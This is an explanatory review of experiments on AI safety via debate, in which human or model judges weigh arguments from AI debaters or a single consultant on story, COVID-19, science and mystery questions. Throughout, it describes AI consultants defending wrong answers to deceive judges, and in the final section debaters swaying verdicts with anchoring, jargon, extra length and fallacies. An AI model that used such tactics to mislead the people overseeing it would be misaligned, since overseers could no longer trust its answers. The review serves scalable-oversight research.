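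Judges could abstain. Those who saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, while those who saw no arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was about 78% with arguments and 81% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to 13–14% in both conditions, and arguments again made no difference.

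A likely explanation for the result is that the judges could already read the story and the most useful passages from it, so the arguments added little. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the cause, because two people rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10 and the average was above 7.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not let their judges read the story. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted, and the system highlighted genuine quotations so that debaters could not pass off invented ones. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn.

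The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve of them were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

score = log₂(final probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds requested)

A judge who asks for two extra rounds scores −0.25 if they end 90% sure of the correct answer and −3.42 if they end 90% sure of the wrong one. A judge who declares 50% immediately scores −1. The rule rewards judges for reporting their real confidence, and the small penalty for each round discourages them from continuing until they have seen most of the story.

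Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. After the penalty for extra rounds, judges averaged −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, where they would have scored better by assigning 50% to each answer at the start.

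The ten-point advantage is uncertain. If each session is treated as independent, a rough 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The researchers also added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the two conditions had a somewhat different mix of participants. They ran partial checks for this difference.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new material per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. As a consultant, it convinced judges 74% of the time when it defended the right answer, but they rejected its answer 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one. Judges can therefore be accurate because a consultant lies badly, so their accuracy against GPT-4 is little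 evidence of how they would do against a better liar.

### Stronger AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a benefit with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words, so that neither format had the advantage of giving the judge more to read.

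The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who best agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They did not select judges by accuracy because a real overseer would have no answer key. On 47 questions, these judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but they answered a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point improvement over this baseline is approximate.

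One way to interpret the improvement is to ask how much of the gap between a judge with no help and a reader of the story it closes:

share of gap closed = (accuracy with debate − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help)

Khan and colleagues did not test people who had read the story. An earlier group of readers got 89% on similar questions. If readers in this study would have scored the same, debate closed 97% of the gap between the 60% baseline and readers' accuracy, or (88 − 60) / (89 − 60). But the study kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. If its readers would have scored 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap.

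| Study | Debaters | What judges saw of the story | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | All of it, for 90 seconds | 71.7%* | 73.3%* with quotations but no arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations but no arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
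| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with no help |

*On the half of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers.

Khan and colleagues also report that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a form of the Bradley-Terry model used to rank chess players, which needs no answer key because it counts only wins:

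probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Most of the evidence for this trend comes from model judges. With those judges, being more persuasive helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. In consultancy, it helped the wrong side more, and the judges' accuracy fell.

The only test of the trend with human judges used two weaker debaters on different questions. Human judges were less accurate with both than with GPT-4-Turbo, which is consistent with the trend. But the two weaker debaters were rated 79 and −60, so the better one should win about 69% of the time, yet people judged their debates with nearly the same accuracy. The researchers conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. The debaters had also never trained on judges' verdicts. Such training could teach them tricks that picking the best of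 16 drafts would not uncover.

### What changed between the failures and the successes

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why debate helped their judges but not earlier judges. Because several things changed at once, the accuracy figures alone can't show which mattered, but other results make some explanations less likely.

Longer debates might discourage lying, because a debater who expects another round has to be ready to defend every claim. But extra rounds by themselves seem to do little. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which also used a model as judge, reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates.

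Their judges could ask questions. Khan and colleagues tested this directly with people and found that judges who only read a finished transcript were just as accurate as judges who took part, even though taking part let a judge direct the debaters to whatever was unclear.

Verified quotations were a smaller change than they seem. The writers in both 2022 experiments had also attached passages taken directly from the story, and in the first, judges could click on a passage to see it in context.

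Practice may have contributed. The judges in Khan et al. worked through seven batches of questions in five weeks before the main test, and those in Michael et al. learned the correct answer after every debate. Selecting good judges was not enough in the second 2022 experiment, which kept only the better half of its judges and still found no benefit.

The remaining differences are that the later experiments hid the story from judges and made a different comparison. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and the best quotations. The later ones tested whether two debaters are better than one consultant, or than no help at all. None of the later comparisons gave people the quotations without the arguments, so the successes are compatible with the earlier finding that arguments add nothing to well-chosen quotations.

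### Were people judging the arguments or the quotations?

Khan and colleagues tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. The arguments seem to have helped the debater defending the wrong answer explain away the evidence.

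Human judges may work in a similar way. Of the 16 who returned a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that judges got wrong and found that in 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly. Often that debater never used a sentence in the story that would have settled the question.

An experiment could settle whether the arguments help judges beyond the quotations by showing some people full debates and others only the quotations from the same debates. Even if both groups did equally well, the second debater would still be useful, because a dishonest consultant can leave out a damaging passage that an opponent would have an incentive to quote. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

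Quotations can also mislead. In the one-turn experiment, each additional passage quoted in support of an answer made workers about four percentage points more likely to choose it. The software can confirm that a passage is genuine, but the judge has to decide whether it supports the conclusion.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Without help, a judge who has never seen the story can do little better than guess, so any honest information helps. It is harder for debate to improve a judge's accuracy when the judge has all the material and could answer the question alone.

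Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test with models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker models. Three of the nine sets of questions came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, everyone saw the same material, and the debaters' only advantage over the judges was ability.

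Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But it clearly beat judges answering alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On the other tasks, its advantage over judges answering alone was small or absent. On the tasks with an article, judges did better when they could read it themselves than when they relied on a debate about it.

Debate had one advantage that these averages don't show. When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge was as likely to believe it when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often and accepted right ones only slightly less often.

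In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when debate helps judges that are weaker than the debaters. One model proposed a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

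Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well the judge identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only about 41%, because that judge never identifies an incorrect solution.

The critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two pairings, so we can't tell from five pairings which matters more. In one of those two, the judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without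 a critic, but in only 31% of those with one. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement brought no further improvement.

Some of this probably applies to people. In the 2022 experiments, too, arguments about the story did not make human judges more accurate when they could consult it themselves. A critic presumably can't improve a verdict if the judge already knows as much as the critic or accepts whatever the critic says.

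The effects measured with model judges may differ in size for people. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, and the best model judge reached 76%. The DeepMind researchers suspect that ordinary training prepares models much better for answering questions than for judging debates, so tests with model judges could understate how much debate helps people. But checking a program line by line is slow and tiring for a person. Michael and colleagues blamed inattention for 38% of the wrong verdicts in debates, even though the transcripts were short. Neither study with model judges measured how often a person would do the checking that seems to make a critic useful.

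### From stories to contested questions

The story questions are almost the opposite of contested ones. Khan and colleagues used only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Michael and colleagues filtered their questions in a similar way, but debaters still rated 10% of them as completely arguable. In those cases, the judge had to guess which answer the question's writer had in mind, whereas a contested question, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, has no writer whose intention settles it.

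A quotation from a story also proves more than one from a study. If the narrator says that the ship turned back, it turned back, because the events exist only in the text. A verified quotation from a traffic study proves only that the study contains those words. The judge still has to decide whether the measurements are sound, whether six months is long enough, and whether another city would get the same result. Software also cannot check whether a debater has quoted the one favourable study out of twenty. An opponent could quote the others, but the judge must then weigh conflicting sources, which rarely happens when both sides quote from one short story.

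Khan and colleagues expect debate to need some form of verifiable evidence, because without it a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story and the judge could not detect it. On many contested questions, one side disputes the sources the other would trust to verify a claim.

In Wachsmuth and colleagues' terms for argument quality, the story test mainly measures whether judges can see that a premise bears on an answer and which of two answers has more support. It hardly tests whether they can judge a premise's acceptability, because verified quotations are guaranteed to be true. It also makes sufficiency easier to judge, because a debate judge only has to decide which side's reasons are stronger, and in these experiments one side was always right. The crowd workers who rated single arguments had to decide whether the reasons were enough, and they agreed poorly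 with experts.

The results with hidden stories are still useful for contested questions, which often contain smaller disputes about documents. Two debaters might disagree about what a traffic study measured, or whether a quotation leaves out an important qualification. The results suggest that practised judges would handle such disputes well, even without reading the documents, though settling them would not resolve a disagreement about values.

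Finally, the judges rarely had a prior view to defend. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% sure of either answer, and the debates were about questions few people care about, such as whether an alien ship works for bounty hunters. Prior belief, which had a large effect on ratings in the studies of political arguments, therefore had almost no chance to affect these judges. To test whether debate still helps when judges do have prior beliefs, Rahman and colleagues recruited people who already held opposing views about COVID-19.

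## Does debate help judges who already hold a view?

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and recruited 68 of them as judges. Half of the judges broadly accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. Because a debate might correct a judge who starts out wrong or mislead one who starts out right, the researchers recorded every judge's answer before and after the debate.

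### Judging claims about COVID-19

GPT-4o screened claims from a fact-checking dataset against six criteria, such as whether a false version of the claim would sound plausible and whether the answer would go out of date quickly. The researchers then picked 121 by hand.

In each session, the judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources the researchers supplied. The judge could question either debater in every round. In consultancy, one copy of GPT-4o argued for an assigned answer. Finally, the judge gave a new verdict and confidence rating, with a written reason.

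A session took about 11 minutes. Judges completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies. After discarding poor-quality work, the researchers had 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

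Judges were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Treating every session as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 4 to 16 points for this advantage. The true uncertainty is larger because the same 68 people produced all 896 sessions. Debates also had two speeches per round, while consultancies had one, so judges may have done better partly because they had more to read.

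Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. They emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was greater for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptical judges. This difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate.

Debate's 4.7-point advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant for sceptical judges. These judges were also slightly more accurate at the start of debates than at the start of consultancies, and adjusting for this reduces the advantage to about 2 points. The difference between the two groups is uncertain too, because it was not significant in a statistical model that accounted for repeated judgments by the same person (p = 0.13, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large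 about 13% of the time).

### A general belief is not the same as a wrong answer

Before they heard any arguments, sceptical judges were almost as accurate as mainstream judges (61% versus 64% across both formats).

This is less surprising given the claims, such as the true claim that cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. A person who trusts masks might reject it because it sounds like an attack on masks, and a person who distrusts them might accept it for the same reason. Neither answer would show much about how well the person understands masks.

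The experiment shows that debate can help people with strong opinions about a subject. It is weaker evidence that debate helps people whose opinions commit them to a wrong answer, because judges' general outlook on COVID-19 was a poor predictor of which claims they would get wrong.

### Switches toward and away from the truth

A 7-point gain could mean that a few judges corrected themselves and nobody else switched, or that many judges switched in both directions. The next table gives the percentage of sessions in which judges switched each way. Rahman and colleagues report some of these figures, and the others follow from the accuracies and how often judges changed their answer.

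| Judges and format | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Sceptical, debate | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 14.9% | 19.9% |

Judges who started out right were less likely to abandon the right answer after a debate (15%) than after a consultancy (31%). Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer at about the same rate after a debate (45%) as after a consultancy (46%).

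The second debater mainly protected judges against bad advice. This is valuable because training in which judges are talked out of correct answers would reward false arguments. But it is a more modest achievement than correcting misconceptions, and more than half of the judges who were wrong before a debate were still wrong after it. Rahman and colleagues write that debate helps sceptical judges who initially misjudge a claim, and cite the 4.7-point advantage. That figure covers all sceptical judges, including those who were right from the start. Of the sceptical judges who began with a wrong answer, 46% corrected it after a debate and 49% after a consultancy.

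Confident mistakes were the hardest to correct. Debate corrected 62% of wrong initial answers that judges held with a confidence of at most 40. For wrong answers held with a confidence of 70 or more, debate corrected 33% and consultancy corrected 42%. That difference between the two formats is small enough to be chance, but the results give no sign that an opposing debater is especially good at changing a confident judge's mind.

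### Why a single adviser did harm

The consultancy results are easier to understand after separating the sessions by whether the consultant agreed with the judge.

Judges switched their answer 75% of the time when a consultant correctly contradicted them and 51% of the time when a consultant wrongly contradicted them. They could therefore tell good advice from bad, but only to some extent.

Giving in to the consultant made judges less accurate overall, because most judges had the right answer to begin with. The consultant was wrong in 140 of the 223 sessions in which the two disagreed. Consultants who contradicted the judge talked 71 judges out of a right answer and 62 out of a wrong one.

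Judges whom the consultant contradicted changed their answer about 60% of the time, which looks more like deference than the resistance that Rahman and colleagues say disagreement often triggered. When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges gave up a right answer in 61% of sessions, compared with 39% for sceptical judges. People who distrust official advice about COVID-19 may also be less willing to trust an AI system that cites scientific papers, which could explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test this. It also doesn't show whether these sceptics would defer more to an adviser they considered an ally.

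The debaters and consultants mostly argued from evidence. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the transcripts for methods of persuasion. Both found that speakers had used conflicting evidence on 67% of claims in debates, compared with 43% to 56% in consultancies. Stories, appeals to empathy and attempts to build rapport were rare. The judges might have done worse against debaters who had learned to use such methods well.

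### Did judges know when they were right?

A judge who admits being unsure does less damage than one who is confident and wrong, because developers can give an uncertain verdict less weight. Judges are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy. For example, when they say they are 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score:

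Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the judge's confidence in their answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% sure scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if wrong. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, whether right or wrong.

Judges did clearly better after debates (0.231) than after consultancies (0.335), where lower scores are better. Always saying 50% would have scored only slightly worse than judges did after debates, and much better than they did after consultancies. Judges were overconfident in both formats, particularly when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

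The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the difference reflects the earlier finding that judges were right more often after a debate. To separate the two, we can imagine a judge who is right 70.1% of the time and always reports 70.1% confidence, which would give a score of 0.701 × 0.299, or about 0.21. A judge with consultancy's accuracy of 60% who always reports 60% confidence would score 0.24.

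| Format | Actual score | Score if every judge had stated the average accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Consultancy | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

Accuracy accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.104 gap between debate and consultancy. The rest comes from how judges expressed their confidence, so debate improved calibration. Even after a debate, judges' overconfidence hurt their scores more than being surer of some answers than others helped.

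The rating scale may have made the judges look worse than they were. When only two answers are possible, nobody should choose one they consider less than 50% likely. Yet some judges initially rated their confidence in their own answer at 40 or below. They probably meant "I'm not very sure", but treating their ratings as probabilities would imply that they thought the other answer was more likely.

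Khan and colleagues also found that people were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy when judging questions about stories. Those judges had no opinion to defend, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on prior beliefs. A likely reason is that a judge who has heard only one side has little idea how much could be said for the other.

### Climate claims and more accurate advisers

Rahman and colleagues also had people judge claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point advantage was on the COVID-19 claims, so the advantage on climate claims was about 4 points.

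Debate would probably find it harder to outperform an ordinary AI assistant than the COVID-19 consultants, which were right only about half the time. If an assistant were right 90% of the time, a judge who accepted all its answers would be too, so the main risk would be rejecting correct answers.

### False beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) linked belief and error much more closely in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well and wrote a true and a false general belief about each. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements that followed from those beliefs.

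One topic is supersonic aircraft, and the false general belief is that they never existed. Someone who believes this should also expect US policy in the 1970s to have covered exploratory research, because there would have been nothing else to regulate. The true statement is that US policy restricted an existing market.

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, as Rahman and colleagues had done, and balanced the experimental groups so that about half of each group began with the false general belief. Each participant evaluated only one debate. In the main test, participants chose between the two specific statements under debate and rated their confidence, then read the debate and answered again.

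Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. They wrote simultaneously for three turns of at most 100 words each, and did not know what the judge believed. Neither had a source that the judge couldn't see, so their advantage over the judge came from what they already knew and how well they could argue.

The researchers also required debaters to stay consistent with the general belief behind their statement. Otherwise the debater with the false statement might have reinterpreted it until it meant nearly the same as the true one. The rule should also have made lying harder, because a debater defending the false statement about US policy had to maintain that no supersonic aircraft had ever flown.

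Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). In a separate group, accuracy went from 51.3% before a consultancy to 48.8% after it, which was not a significant change.

### How strong is the evidence for a gain?

The percentages match 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. With so few judges, the final accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% interval from about 47% to 68%, so it is not statistically distinguishable from chance. The improvement is statistically significant, but it looks large partly because the judges started below 50%.

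Their low start may have been bad luck. Every other group of human judges in the study started between 50% and 52%. If some of the 92 were guessing and guessed badly the first time, they would tend to do better on a second guess even if they learned nothing from the debate. The significance test allows for chance in both sets of answers, so the result is still evidence that debate helped, but 16 points is probably an overestimate of how much it would help a new group. Measured from 50%, the gain would be about 8 points.

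Members of two more groups also answered alone before and after reading a debate, then discussed it with other people or with language models. Before any discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither rise was significant after correction. The percentages match groups of 127 and 105 people. Combining them with the original 92 gives a rise from about 48% to 59%, a better estimate of the effect than any one group's result.

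Carro and colleagues report that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. They tested the before-and-after change in each group separately, but a significant change in one group and not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Final accuracy was 8.9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. If the consultancy percentages represent 39 right answers out of 80, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24 points. Debate may well be better, but the sample is too small to show it.

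The overall percentages also can't show which judges changed their minds. A rise from 41% to 58% could come mostly from judges who gave up a false general belief, or from judges with a true general belief who had initially misjudged the specific statement.

### Does a correction carry over to related claims?

If a debate about US policy convinces someone that supersonic aircraft existed, that person should also do better on other questions about supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues tested this with another group of judges, who answered a question about one claim, read the debate about it, and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic.

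In the aircraft example, the second question is about an accident in 2000. The true statement is that the accident involved a commercial flight and disrupted the market, and the false one is that it involved a test flight and showed that such aircraft could not work. A judge who had learned from the first debate that airlines operated supersonic aircraft could work out the answer without knowing anything about the accident.

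Judges were 50.6% accurate on the first claim before the debate and 58.4% accurate on the second claim after it. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transfers, but the final accuracy was not significantly above chance, with a 95% interval from 49% to 67%. The judges also answered different questions before and after the debate, so some of the difference could be due to question difficulty.

The researchers argue for transfer mainly on the grounds that these judges did about as well as those asked about the debated claim itself, with final accuracies only 0.8 points apart. But the interval for that difference ran from −15 to 13 points, so most of the benefit could still disappear when the question changes. The similar accuracies are also weak evidence of transfer because neither group was clearly better than chance.

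Transfer would be an important result if a larger study confirmed it, because judges who learn something general from a debate need fewer debates. This test favoured transfer, because the researchers constructed the claims so that the same general belief answered all of them, and told the debaters to argue in line with that belief. The claims in real disputes are less closely related. For example, someone who learns that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones has learned very little about vaccines.

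### Comparing the two studies

| | Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A familiar public controversy | Unfamiliar science and technology |
| Source of the claims | An expert-checked dataset | Written by the researchers |
| Did the general belief imply an answer? | Rarely | Yes, by design |
| Debaters | GPT-4o with reference sources | Claude Opus 4.5 without a hidden source |
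| Judge's part in the debate | Could ask questions in each round | Read a finished debate |
| Debates per judge | 8.8 on average | 1 |
| Accuracy before and after debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Accuracy before and after consultancy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In both studies, judges' accuracy rose after debate and fell slightly after consultancy in which the consultant had been assigned a side. Combining the second study's three groups puts its gain from debate at about 10 points, closer to the first study's gain of about 7.

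Final accuracy was about 12 points higher for the judges of COVID-19 claims, but their accuracy was also much higher at the start. They had probably heard about masks and vaccines for years, and most already had the right answer. They also judged several claims on one subject, so facts from one debate might have helped them in a later one. Carro and colleagues prevented this by giving each person a single debate. That makes the effect of one debate easier to isolate, but it doesn't reflect the practice that someone who supervised AI systems for a living would have.

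Access to sources may also matter. GPT-4o could cite scientific papers, while the judges of unfamiliar science had to choose between two confident accounts of up to 300 words each. If one debater said that supersonic airliners had flown and the other denied it, a judge who had never heard of them had no quotation to check. Khan and colleagues predicted that debate would work poorly in such cases.

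Judges ended up less accurate with Claude Opus 4.5 than with GPT-4o, but the two studies differ in nearly every other respect too, so we can't conclude that stronger debaters are better at deceiving judges. A fair test would use the same claims and judges, and change only the debaters.

Neither study quite tests the most worrying judge on a contested question, someone whose strongly held belief leads directly to the wrong answer. The COVID-19 sceptics probably held their beliefs strongly, but those beliefs rarely decided their answers. In the second study, the false belief did imply the false answer, but few people are attached to the idea that supersonic aircraft never existed, and many participants had perhaps never thought about it before the survey. Studies of single arguments found the largest effects of belief among people with extreme views on subjects such as abortion and gun control,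 and a debate experiment could recruit such people as judges. It would need factual claims on which each side's general position implies a definite answer, and the correct answers should contradict the left's position on some claims and the right's on others.

### How model judges compared with people

Carro and colleagues gave the same task to language models. The following results are for models without any instructions about what to believe.

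| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model with publicly available weights, became significantly worse. The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. That describes the changes fairly well, but all five larger models were still far more accurate than people after the debate. They had answered most questions correctly beforehand, so they had few errors to correct and many correct answers that debate could lead them to change.

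The researchers instructed some model judges to hold the false general belief so that they would start out wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. It is hard to know what these numbers mean for people with false beliefs, because a model instructed to believe something may keep its answer to follow the instructions, even if it rates the other side's argument as better.

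Rahman and colleagues also assigned beliefs to models but got a different result. GPT-4o role-played each human judge using that person's age, education, politics and opinions about COVID-19. It judged 78.5% of debates correctly when the debaters were told whom it was playing, and 77.3% when they weren't. Without a role, it judged 69.8% correctly, almost the same as the human judges' 70.1%.

The researchers see this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced AI systems. But GPT-4o also wrote the arguments, and it might have seen discussion of these public claims during training. The role also didn't help it imitate the person. After debates, it gave the same verdict as the human judge 66.1% of the time with the role and 67.9% without it. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated, so GPT-4o's verdict in a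 person's role does little to help predict which mistakes that person would make.

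## Can a debater win by presentation rather than truth?

Comparing debate with consultancy shows whether a second debater helps, but it doesn't measure how many verdicts depend on presentation. Measuring that requires changing how debaters present their cases while keeping the facts the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues did this with detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

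### Four mysteries in 68 versions

The researchers had two language models debate who did it in four short mysteries, such as one about a missing diamond necklace. One model accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. Both models worked from the same story, which the judge never saw, and neither could invent facts. Each side described the scene, argued for its accusation, and then rebutted the other side.

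The researchers generated an ordinary debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a common bias. For the anchoring slant, they repeatedly referred back to the opening facts, because people tend to give too much weight to what they hear first. The other three slants added unnecessary length, professional-sounding jargon, or a logical fallacy such as a false dilemma. The researchers applied each slant twice to the true side and twice to the false side of every story, which produced 64 slanted debates in addition to the four ordinary ones.

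The project's web page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, describes testing whether the winner changes when the same advantage moves from one side to the other. Each slant favored the true side as often as the false side, so its influence on judges can be measured separately from the strength of the case.

Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people through Prolific. Each person judged one debate and could earn a bonus by identifying who had accused the culprit. The researchers excluded 31 people from the analysis, 29 of them for reading faster than 400 words per minute. That rule was not in their preregistered plan.

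### Verdicts followed the slant

Among the remaining 369 judges, slanting a side shifted verdicts toward it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Debate | Judges | Chose the side that spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| No slant | 72 | 70.8% |
| First side slanted | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second side slanted | 149 | 49.7% |

When the slant moved from the second side to the first, the first side's share of the verdicts rose by 17.2 points. The reported shift is half of that:

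shift = ½ × (66.9 − 49.7) = 8.6

Halving the difference gives the average effect of slanting one side, if a slant helps either side about equally. The ordinary debates don't fit this assumption well. The first side did slightly worse with a slant than without one, and it lost 21 points when its opponent had the slant. The researchers' statistical model implies that the first side should have won 61% of the ordinary debates, but it won 71%. With only 72 judges, a gap of that size could be due to chance. There is therefore good evidence that it matters which side has the slant, but weaker evidence that adding a slant to an ordinary speech reliably helps.

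The next table shows the effect of each type of slant and how many judges could identify the slant when asked after their verdict.

| Slant | Shift toward the slanted side | 95% interval | Named the slanted side | Also named the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% | 21% |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% | 8% |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% | 8% |
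| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% | 8% |

No single type had a statistically significant effect, since only 72 to 76 people judged each one. The differences between types are also small enough to be due to chance, so the order of the rows means little. The longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, and judges who preferred them may have been responding to that reason, which would hardly be a bias.

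The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of a typical slanted speech. Liu and colleagues had six language models judge the debates before showing them to people. They kept a slanted debate only if at least one model switched toward the slanted side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. Every slant that people saw had therefore already worked on a model. This selection limits what the result shows about how much jargon sways people in general, but training a debater on verdicts also selects for whatever has worked before, with far more attempts than these speeches had.

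### Accuracy hid the effect

Judges identified the culprit just over 51% of the time in both the slanted and the ordinary debates. The slants had pushed some judges toward the truth and others away from it, and these effects cancelled out, so accuracy alone would not have shown that presentation made a difference.

An accuracy of 51% is no better than guessing, and far below what human judges achieved with verified quotations in the science-fiction debates. Judges of the mysteries had to decide between two interpretations of the same facts, and the wrong answer had been selected for its plausibility. Presentation may sway people more when they can't tell from the evidence who is right, so it might matter less where the evidence is clear. But the evidence on contested questions is often unclear, as it was in the mysteries.

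### Few judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, 55% of the people who judged slanted debates said they had noticed biased arguing, as did 49% of those who judged ordinary debates, which had no deliberate slant. Only 30% of judges correctly named the slanted side, and 11% also named the type of slant. Some of these answers must have been lucky guesses.

The 88 judges who correctly identified the biased side had voted for it less often than other judges (48% compared with 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a slant leads people to discount the argument. That is plausible, but the judges identified the biased side after voting, so some may have called a side biased because they had just rejected it.

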